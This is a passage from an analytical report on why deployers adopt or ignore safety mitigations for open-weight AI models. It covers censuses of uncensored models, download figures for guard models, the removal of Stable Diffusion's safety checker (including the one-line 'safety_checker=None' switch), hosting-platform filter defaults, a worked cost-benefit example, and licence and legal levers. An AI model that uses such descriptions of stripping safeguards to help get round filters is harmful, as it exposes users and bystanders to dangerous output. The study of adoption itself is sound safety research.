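Even this comparison is biased toward the uncensored model. CensorTune comes only in sizes from 0.5B to 3B, while the uncensored version goes up to 72B, and many people would choose a larger model regardless of its refusals. Visitors probably also come to the account looking for uncensored models. Still, the account's ordinary copy of Kimi K2, a much larger model, had 11,000 pulls, compared with 609 for its uncensored version.

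These numbers can change quickly too. The same listing shows 37,800 pulls for the account's uncensored gpt-oss, while *gpt-oss-abliterated*, a page from mid-June 2026, shows 139,400. The listing appears to be about two months older, so the model may have gained some 100,000 pulls in that time. The pages don't show how many pulls came from automated jobs.

### A census of uncensored models

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find all the uncensored models on Hugging Face. The site already hosted more than 700,000 language models in June 2024, and installing one takes at least ten minutes, so they couldn't test every model. They searched for 15 terms, such as "uncensored" and "NSFW", and for the names of 41 mainstream models. These searches, plus some models from other sources, gave them 17,104 candidates.

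Many of the candidates' pages had no information on whether the model refuses harmful requests, so the team inferred this from related models and training data. They drew a graph linking models to their parents and training datasets, then trained a classifier on examples with known labels. For instance, if a model's parent doesn't refuse harmful requests and its training data contain harmful text, the model is probably uncensored too. The classifier labelled 11,598 of the candidates uncensored as of July 2025.

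The team then gave 55 harmful prompts to each of 84 models that the classifier had labelled uncensored. These models answered 69.3% of the prompts, while 22 models labelled censored answered 23.1%. The labels therefore reflect a difference in behaviour, although the uncensored models still refused nearly a third of the prompts.

The figures for uncensored models (11,598) and for all models on the hub (700,000) are from different years, and the researchers examined only the 17,104 candidates. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1.7%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of the hub's models that are uncensored.

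### Why the average download count misleads

The 11,598 uncensored models had an average of 15,461 all-time downloads each, but a typical one may have far fewer, because a few very popular models can raise the average. For example, if nine models have 100 downloads each and a tenth has 150,000, the average is about 15,000.

The real distribution is similarly lopsided. Multiplying the average by the number of models gives about 179 million total downloads, and the ten most popular models account for about 85 million of these, or 47%. Only 7.9% of the models have more than 10,000 downloads, so at least 92% are below the average. Without the top ten, the average is about 8,100. That is still too high to represent a typical model, because 15 of the remaining models have more than a million downloads each.

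The most downloaded model on the list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with about 20 million downloads. Most people would not call it uncensored, since it never had safety training and so had no refusals to remove. Lin and colleagues include it because they count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, not just copies whose refusals were deliberately removed. GPT-J and three GPT-Neo models, all early base models, are also in the top ten. Together, these five models account for about 50 million downloads, or 28% of the total.

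Many people download a base model to fine-tune it, and some of them may be adding refusals, so the 179 million downloads are a poor measure of the demand for models without safeguards.

Lin and colleagues also found that 1,916 of the models (16.5%) carried Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audiences" label. They treat this as the share that Hugging Face has identified as breaking its content policy. However, the label only adds a warning to the model's page, which is much milder than removing the model.

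Researchers could use the same method to count safer fine-tunes. They could start with public safety datasets such as STAR-1 and SafeChain, follow the links to models trained on them, and test a sample for refusals and over-refusal. Han and Takahashi's check of model cards gives a rough idea of how often developers advertise such work, but not of how many people use the resulting models.

### Evidence from applications and discussions

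Applications are better evidence of use than downloads, because somebody has built something with the model. Lin and colleagues started with 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services and narrowed them down to 188 that seemed to generate uncensored text. They could identify the models used by 65 of these from settings pages, online discussions and network traffic, and 52 of the 65 used at least one model from the uncensored list.

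Those 52 applications used 98 different open-source uncensored models, less than 1% of the 11,598 on the list. The true share in use must be higher, since the team couldn't identify the models behind most of the 188 applications and many people run models privately. But the low figure suggests that a model's presence on the hub is weak evidence that anyone has built a product with it.

The team also searched GitHub for the names of the uncensored models and found 1,045 projects. Two security professionals spent seven days reading the documentation and code, and confirmed that 229 of the projects used such a model. Most of the 229 were benign services for running a model locally, but 14, including one that imitates Hitler, were for "not safe for work" (NSFW) role-play or storytelling, which the paper classes as malicious.

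Researchers could study guards in the same way, but they would have to read the code even more carefully. A project that mentions Llama Guard might use it to block messages, compare it with other guards, or list it in a menu without running it. The code might also log the guard's result and send the answer anyway.

Llama Guard 4's Hugging Face page lists 100 Spaces (small web applications) that use the guard, though such a round number may be the most the page can display. Judging by their names, the Spaces include a hackathon entry, a benchmark for guards and a translation tool. Only the translation tool sounds like it might have ordinary users, and what it uses the guard for is unclear from its name.

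Three other kinds of evidence could get closer to production use, and each has its own bias:

- **Server scans.** Researchers can search the internet for model servers that anyone can reach and ask each one which models it has installed. But this finds mostly servers whose owners have been careless about security, and a careful deployer's guard is likely to be on a private network.
- **Surveys of deployers.** A survey can ask whether a guard blocks messages or only logs them. Companies with good safety practices may be more willing to answer, and the person who fills in the form may not know what the engineers installed.
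- **Records from hosted services.** Providers know how many messages each guard checks, which would be n in the formula above. They don't usually know what the customer does with the verdict.

Online discussions offer some indirect evidence. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, collected discussions from the Hugging Face pages of 38 popular models, including gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and several Llama models. They read and classified a random sample of 662 threads by topic. Only four threads concerned bias or moderation, compared with 137 about access and licensing and 121 about getting a model to run.

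People rarely write about safety on these pages. This is only weak evidence about how many people use guard models, because someone with a question about Llama Guard would probably ask it on Llama Guard's own page. Liu and colleagues also excluded models whose discussions were mostly political, such as Perplexity's version of R1, and those discussions may have included complaints about moderation.

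### Two ways to read low numbers

The table may mean that hardly anyone uses these mitigations. The guards have about 1% or less of their parent models' downloads, and RealSafe-R1 was downloaded only a few dozen times in its first days. If so, most people who install an open-weight model have only the safeguards its developer trained into it.

Downloads could instead greatly understate a guard's reach, because one copy can protect many users. Lin and colleagues traced two of the models used by Muah.AI, a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, to uncensored models on Hugging Face. The operator needed to download each of those models only once. If a service of that size ran a guard, one download of the guard would cover all its users and every chat model it offered.

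The 20b guard would check as many conversations as its parent takes part in only if each guard download covered 171 times as many conversations as each parent download. That could happen if most of the guard's downloads come from large services and most of the parent's come from automated tests and hobbyists. The reverse is also possible, since researchers download guards to compare them. Under the second reading, then, the guards' numbers might be better than they look, but there is no reason to think they are.

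It helps safer fine-tunes much less. A guard can benefit from a popular chat model, because everyone who installs the model is a potential user of the guard. A safer fine-tune gains a user only when someone chooses it over its parent. One large service could still give it thousands of users with one download, but the same is true of the parent and the uncensored version. All three are also similar files that do the same job, so the counting rules should affect them in roughly the same way. RealSafe-R1's low numbers are therefore stronger evidence of low adoption than the guards' numbers.

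A fine-tune with few downloads can still influence other models. A developer may use its training examples in the next official release, and people who install that release would benefit without having heard of the fine-tune or adding to its download count. This could apply particularly to STAR-1, whose makers published the dataset as well as the models.

Guard developers could measure production use more directly by adding an optional report to their software. If a deployer turned it on, the software would send the developer weekly totals of the messages checked and blocked, without their text. Many deployers choose open-weight models to keep their data private, so some would refuse. But even 50 reports from working applications would be better evidence of the guard's use than a monthly count that can fall by 89% between April and August.

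## Why are some mitigations installed and others ignored?

Some deployers have never heard of the guards and safer fine-tunes they could use. Others know about them but expect them to cost more than they save. The owner of the shop that sells cleaning products could check this for a runtime guard with a simple comparison. Over a year, the guard pays for itself if:

A × L > C + D + W + E

- A is the number of harmful answers the guard prevents.
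- L is the average loss to the shop from one harmful answer, such as compensation or lost customers.
- C is the cost of the extra computing.
- D is the cost of the delay, since a few customers leave if answers take longer.
- W is the cost of refusing harmless messages by mistake.
- E is the cost of the engineering time to install and test the guard.

Under the previous section's invented assumptions, the guard checks 73,000 messages a year and prevents about 13 harmful answers. The other figures here are also invented, including the 1% rate at which the guard blocks harmless messages.

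| Yearly item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Loss the shop avoids | 13 answers × $100 | $1,300 |
| Computing | – | $300 |
| Delay | – | $50 |
| Wrongly refused customers | 730 refusals × $1 | $730 |
| Engineering time | 10 hours × $60 | $600 |
| Total cost | – | $1,680 |

The guard costs the shop $380 more than it saves, so the owner leaves it out. If her hosting company had already connected it, she might need one hour of engineering time instead of ten. The total cost would fall to $1,140, and she would keep the guard. But if it blocked 5% of harmless messages, the wrong refusals alone would cost $3,650, and she would switch it off even if someone else had installed it.

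The $100 covers only what the shop itself loses. Suppose each harmful answer also does an average of $900 of harm to people who have no dealings with the shop, such as the neighbours of a customer who makes toxic gas on purpose. The guard then prevents $13,000 of harm in total for $1,680. But the neighbours will probably never learn where the recipe came from, and the shop will never pay for their injuries. The owner therefore leaves out their $11,700 and counts only the remaining $1,300, which is less than the guard costs.

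If a court made the shop pay a tenth of the neighbours' losses, L would rise from $100 to $190, and the guard would save the shop $2,470, which is more than the guard costs. An owner who cares about the neighbours may install the guard even at a loss.

Self-interest gives the shop more reason to guard against accidents than against deliberate misuse, because the people injured by careless advice about bleach are often its own customers, who can complain or sue. Partnership on AI draws a related distinction between product safety, which protects individual users, and public safety. It suggests that deliberate misuse may require public measures, such as biosecurity rules, as well as product safeguards.

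### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

When Stability AI publicly released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, in August 2022, it included a classifier, on by default, to remove unwanted images. In the standard version, users got a black square in place of any image that triggered the classifier. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* said that users could readily adjust its settings.

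The safety checker soon became even easier to switch off. In a new version of diffusers, a software library for running such models, developers could disable it by adding "safety_checker=None" to one line of code, according to *Lesson 9 official topic*, a thread on the forum of the programming course fast.ai. The post warned readers not to do this in anything public-facing.

Many people ran Stable Diffusion through a free program called Stable Diffusion web UI, where the NSFW filter was off by default. *Stable Diffusion web UI* (2022), a copy of the program's files, dates the filter's complete removal to 10 December 2022. In *remove NSFW filter and its dependency*, the developer, AUTOMATIC, told anyone who still wanted the filter to look among the program's extensions. AUTOMATIC1111 (2022) had put up the page for the replacement, *stable-diffusion-webui-nsfw-censor*, 20 minutes earlier. By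 October 2024 it had 116 GitHub stars. Stars are a weak measure of use, but 116 is very few for an extension to such a widely used program.

The 2022 installer for InvokeAI, a rival program, made each user choose whether the NSFW checker would be on by default, according to the program's *NSFW Checker*.

InvokeAI's *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker* says that the checker needs 1.2 gigabytes of graphics memory on top of the 3.4 that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses, and adds about a second per image. It doesn't run successfully on graphics cards with less than six gigabytes. A hobbyist making pictures at home would get almost no benefit in return for the extra memory and time, since nobody else sees the images and an unwanted one is easy to delete.

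The balance of benefits and drawbacks is different for a company that makes images for other people. In May 2024 Livepeer, a network that runs video and AI jobs for other developers' applications, added the same safety checker to its software. In *feat(text-to-image): integrate NSFW safety checker*, rickstaa (2024) first made the checker optional and then switched it on by default. Livepeer adopted it well after hobbyist programs had dropped it, so the checker's faults can't fully explain why those programs dropped it.

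The history is weaker evidence about defaults themselves. A default has the most effect on people who don't care much, because anyone with a strong preference will change it. Many users of image generators had a strong preference, and the checker was easy to remove. A guard that is on by default in a shop's chatbot might stay on much longer, since the owner has no particular wish to see what it blocks.

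Stability AI removed NSFW images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, a safeguard that users could not turn off in the settings. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said that an open model could not include both children and NSFW content, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Parts of the community objected, and they could keep using the earlier version.

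### What hosting platforms switch on

A deployer who rents an open-weight model from a hosting platform inherits the platform's defaults. These vary considerably, judging by documentation from Microsoft, AWS (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*), Eachlabs (*Safety Checker*) and Runware (*Is there a way to filter out NSFW content?*). *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* sets out separate rules for Microsoft's older portal.

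| Platform | Before the deployer does anything | Can the deployer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, models sold by Azure | A default guardrail checks prompts and answers | Only with Microsoft's approval |
| Microsoft Foundry (classic), serverless models | A content filter is on for most language models | Yes, separately for each deployment |
| Amazon Bedrock | The customer has to create a guardrail first | The customer decides, or a central security team does |
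| Eachlabs, image models | A safety checker is on | Yes, on some models |
| Runware, image models | The customer sets up the filtering | The customer decides |

Microsoft's approval process is the strongest of these defaults, because a deployer who finds the filter annoying has to apply to Microsoft to turn it off and wait for an answer, which takes more time and effort than changing a setting. In the older portal, a deployer can turn the filter off with a switch, and the filter also stays off if the deployer connects to the model through certain other interfaces. A developer who picks one of those interfaces for convenience could launch a chatbot without realising that it has no filter.

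The default filter also has gaps. For text models, it blocks hateful, violent, sexual and self-harm content of medium severity or higher, and checks prompts for jailbreaks. For two of Meta's open-weight Llama models that accept pictures, Microsoft says the filter covers only the text. If the shop rented one of these models and let customers upload photographs of product labels, the filter would not check the photographs.

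Deployers can also misread the settings. In the newer portal, "Low" is the strictest setting because it flags content of low severity and above, but Microsoft labels it "least restrictive". An agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the model it runs on, so a company could set up strict checks for a model and lose them by building an agent with looser ones.

Amazon's system suits large organisations. In April 2026, AWS began letting a central team impose one guardrail on every account in a company, and AWS charges for each guardrail enforced. The team sets up the guardrail once, so each application takes less engineering time, and the people who build each chatbot no longer decide whether to use it. The central team is also more likely to consider damage to the company's reputation, which a single product team might ignore.

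None of this currently helps the shop, because it runs its model on its own server. Even for deployers who rent, a platform's default is usually its own filter rather than one published by an outsider. But platforms can also bring community guards to deployers. Together AI's *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023) announced that customers could add Llama Guard to any of more than 100 hosted open models with one extra parameter, or use a safety model of their own. If a platform made a community guard the default, that guard could protect thousands of applications whose developers had never heard of it.

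### Making guards easier to install

Two recent developments could reduce engineering time, which was over a third of the shop's costs in the example. Amazon now hosts gpt-oss-safeguard, according to AWS's *OpenAI* page, so a deployer can use the larger version without buying an expensive graphics card. Mozilla.ai publishes any-guardrail, a free software library that lets developers use many guards through one interface.

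The library's documentation page for *gpt-oss-safeguard* shows how this works. The deployer gives the library a written policy and a text to check. The library passes both to the guard and adds an instruction to end the reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. It then converts the reply into a standard result, whose "valid" field is true for a safe text and false for a violation. If the reply contains no readable verdict, the library treats the text as unsafe. The shop's developer therefore doesn't have to write a template or work out what to do when a guard answers a question instead of classifying it.

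Switching to another guard takes less new code, but the results may still mean different things. gpt-oss-safeguard returns only a verdict, not a score, so a deployer who had set a score threshold for another guard could not use it here. The library also has no separate place for the chat model's answer when it uses this guard, so to check whether an answer such as "Yes, you can use both together" is dangerous, the developer has to paste the customer's question into the same text.

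Easy installation isn't enough when people don't want the product, judging by CensorTune's low numbers on Ollama. Users of Stable Diffusion web UI could also install the replacement filter from inside the program, but few seem to have done so. any-guardrail has better prospects because its likely users are developers who have already decided they want a guard. It could save them a few hours and make it easier to compare several guards before choosing one. It does much less for an owner who has never considered installing a guard.

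### The cost of wrong refusals

The Stable Diffusion checker also shows how mistakes can make a deployer give up on a guard. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports that the checker blacked out 4,620 images, or 1.76% of the dataset. Some were clearly errors, such as pictures for the term "system clock", and the checker also let some sexual images through. The paper calls the checker's workings obfuscated and poorly documented, and cites research showing that it did not filter violence and gore.

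The 1.76% includes correct decisions, so the false-positive rate must be lower. But a deployer who can't find out why the checker flags a clock has no good way to fix the error. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) used different classifiers to identify inappropriate images because the built-in checker had a high false-positive rate.

The evidence on how users react to refusals is mostly anecdotal. In *Remove censorship*, a discussion on Hugging Face, someone complained that a public image generator would not make "even a harmless image of a girl in a swimsuit". Someone replied that the service would not exist without the filter, and another participant pointed out that similar services on the site had no filter. A few comments can't show how many users felt this way or how many left, but they show that a user who dislikes a filter may have an easy alternative.

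Even a correct refusal can be unwelcome. *So you want to add AI image generation to your website?* describes the default filter as pretty good at catching the rare sexual image that an ordinary prompt produces, but the user then got a black square, which was not much better. It proposes a model with the filter built in, which would produce an acceptable picture instead. A text guard can do something similar by having the chat model rewrite a dangerous answer. This makes each refusal less disruptive without changing how many there are.

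Recent guards still make many mistakes on difficult questions. In Mozilla.ai's tests, *gpt-oss-safeguard* wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless prompts from XSTest and 44% of those from OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that look suspicious. The results page doesn't include the number of prompts or the policy the guard applied, and a better policy might reduce both figures. The rates would be lower on everyday questions, but the shop's owner should still test a guard on her own customers' questions before trusting a published average.

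Some deployers keep a guard despite over-refusal. The image generator in the Hugging Face discussion kept its filter despite the complaint, and Livepeer enabled a checker whose faults others had documented. A service open to the public may lose more from one illegal or shocking image than from many irritated users. If the shop owner expected a harmful answer to cost her $1,000 instead of $100, she too would accept several thousand wrong refusals a year.

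### Unknown publishers

A deployer also has to decide whether to trust whoever made the mitigation. She has good reason to be cautious, since the counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter stole passwords. Even an honest author may have tested a patch badly. She can run her own tests, but they might take more effort than the guard is worth. If she recognizes the author, she can skip some of this work, which probably helps explain why the most downloaded text guards come from large companies.

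Many people install models and tools from publishers they know little about. The uncensored models from the account huihui-ai have many thousands of downloads, and a developer known only as AUTOMATIC1111 wrote the web UI for Stable Diffusion. Both publishers offered something people wanted. A safer fine-tune usually benefits its users less, so even a slight doubt about its author may deter them.

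An NSFW image classifier from Falconsai, a much less familiar name than Meta or OpenAI, is a better counter-case because it is itself a safety tool. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, reports that it was the second most downloaded model on Hugging Face in December 2025, with 90.5 million monthly downloads. Automated jobs may account for much of that number, but it suggests that an obscure publisher can succeed with a guard that solves a problem deployers already have. A website that lets strangers upload pictures can lose advertisers or face legal trouble over what they post, so most of the harm the classifier prevents would fall on the website itself.

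### When the model changes first

Deployers often replace their models, which makes a safer fine-tune of the old model useless to them. Suppose the shop's owner spends $600 testing a safer version of her model. That comes to $300 a year if she keeps it for two years, but $1,200 a year if she changes models every six months and tests a new safer version each time. She could instead keep the same guard throughout and repeat only a short test after each change.

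Developers also need time to make a safer fine-tune. RealSafe-R1 came out about three months after DeepSeek's R1, so a deployer who kept each model for six months would already have used half that time. Enkrypt AI was faster and published its version in the same month as R1. But a deployer in a hurry may prefer the next official release, which is likely to be more capable and to have new safety training.

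A guard can last a long time. Livepeer adopted the Stable Diffusion checker 21 months after its release, when Stability AI had already moved on to newer models. But guards do age, because attackers find new tricks and people start using chatbots for new things. Meta has replaced Llama Guard several times since Together AI offered the original in 2023.

Old models can also stay in use longer than their developers expect. The uncensored version of DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, for example, still had many downloads more than a year after its last update. People who have built a working product around a model have a reason not to change the model. Some of them might still adopt a safer fine-tune of an old model, but they are probably hard to reach because people who are happy with a model rarely go back to its download page.

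### The ROOST Model Community

ROOST, an organisation that builds open tools for online safety, is trying to raise adoption by bringing together the makers and users of guards. It worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard and started the ROOST Model Community at the same time. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the community as a place for researchers and practitioners who use open models to protect online spaces. ROOST also stresses that nobody can withdraw gpt-oss-safeguard later, which might reassure deployers who don't want to depend on one company.

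On 8 December 2025, ROOST, Hugging Face and OpenAI held a hackathon in San Francisco for 75 people from technology companies, universities and non-profits. OpenAI offered up to $50,000 in credits to selected participants. The teams could work on written policies, test models, or try gpt-oss-safeguard in a real application. Chang and colleagues describe several of the projects:

- One team examined what the guard considers acceptable when it has no policy to follow.
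- Another tested policies and prompts in languages other than English, particularly for humanitarian aid.
- A third built an assistant for staff who review appeals against moderation decisions.
- Others looked for signs of distress in transcribed speech, and checked whether the guard's written reasoning helps to group similar toxic messages.

The organisers concluded that no single model suits every organisation and that people need to adapt existing tools to their own rules and budgets. They also found that safety staff are often isolated within their companies and want places to experiment with others. This suggests an obstacle missing from the shop's calculation. A deployer willing to pay for a guard may have nobody to ask which one to choose or how to write a policy for it.

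Chang and colleagues don't report that any participant put a hackathon project into service. They cite as evidence of interest that gpt-oss-safeguard passed 40,000 monthly downloads within about six weeks of its release. Those downloads could be for testing as easily as for use in applications, and OpenAI's name and the launch publicity probably contributed. The organisers planned more hackathons elsewhere in 2026, and more tools.

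Neither this announcement nor Mozilla.ai's page for the guard in any-guardrail gives the number of working applications that use it. ROOST could find out fairly easily by asking the 75 participants, a year after the event, whether they use an open guard in a working application. Asking the same of people who applied but didn't get a place would help separate the hackathon's effect from the enthusiasm of those who went.

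### Can a licence or a law require it?

Stable Diffusion's original licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), requires users to "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model" (clause 7). The licensor also reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the licence, remotely or otherwise, and to update the model electronically, but it has no practical way to do either when the model is on a private computer.

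The update clause came from BigScience, the research project that built the language model BLOOM. The RAIL Initiative, a group that promotes such licences, says the clause was for exceptional cases in which a new version fixed a serious and potentially harmful failure in a model. Some users objected because the clause could be read as requiring them to pay for every update, even when the new version was worse. A later licence, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the requirement. A narrower clause covering only urgent safety fixes might have met the objection, but somebody would have had to decide which fixes were urgent.

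The clause would have done little for community mitigations anyway. "The latest version of the Model" most naturally means the licensor's latest version, so an outsider's safer fine-tune would count only if the licensor adopted it. The licence also doesn't require users to keep the safety checker on. It forbids certain uses, such as exploiting minors or harassing people, and leaves users to decide how to avoid them. A deployer could remove the checker and still comply, as long as nobody then used the model for a forbidden purpose.

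The licensor has the clearest right to enforce these terms. The RAIL Initiative recommends that the licensor contact the user first, then ask the hosting platform to take down a model that breaks the licence, and go to court only as a last resort. Anyone else who notices a violation can report it to the licensor or the platform. A takedown can remove a published copy, but not an old version running on the shop's server, which the licensor would probably never discover.

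The licence also requires anyone who passes the model on to include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreements. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) points out that they have to make the restrictions enforceable but don't have to enforce them, and that the licence doesn't make clear who could. A contractor who supplies the shop with a fine-tuned model must put the restrictions in the contract, but he can apparently ignore what the shop does afterwards. Partnership on AI warns more generally that responsibility can fall "through the cracks" when so many parties handle a model.

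Regulators can enforce legislation whether or not the licensor is willing to act. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places most duties on the providers of AI systems and some on deployers, and takes effect in stages. The deployer of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must follow the provider's instructions for use and arrange human oversight. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider under the Act and take on the heavier duties. National authorities supervise these systems, and the European Commission's AI Office oversees the developers of general-purpose models.

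A chatbot that answers questions about limescale is unlikely to count as high-risk, so these duties probably wouldn't require the shop to install anything. They could matter more to an employer that uses an open-weight model to sort job applications. The Act doesn't require that employer to install a particular guard or patch, but if the system provider's instructions for use include a guard, the employer could break the law by leaving it out.
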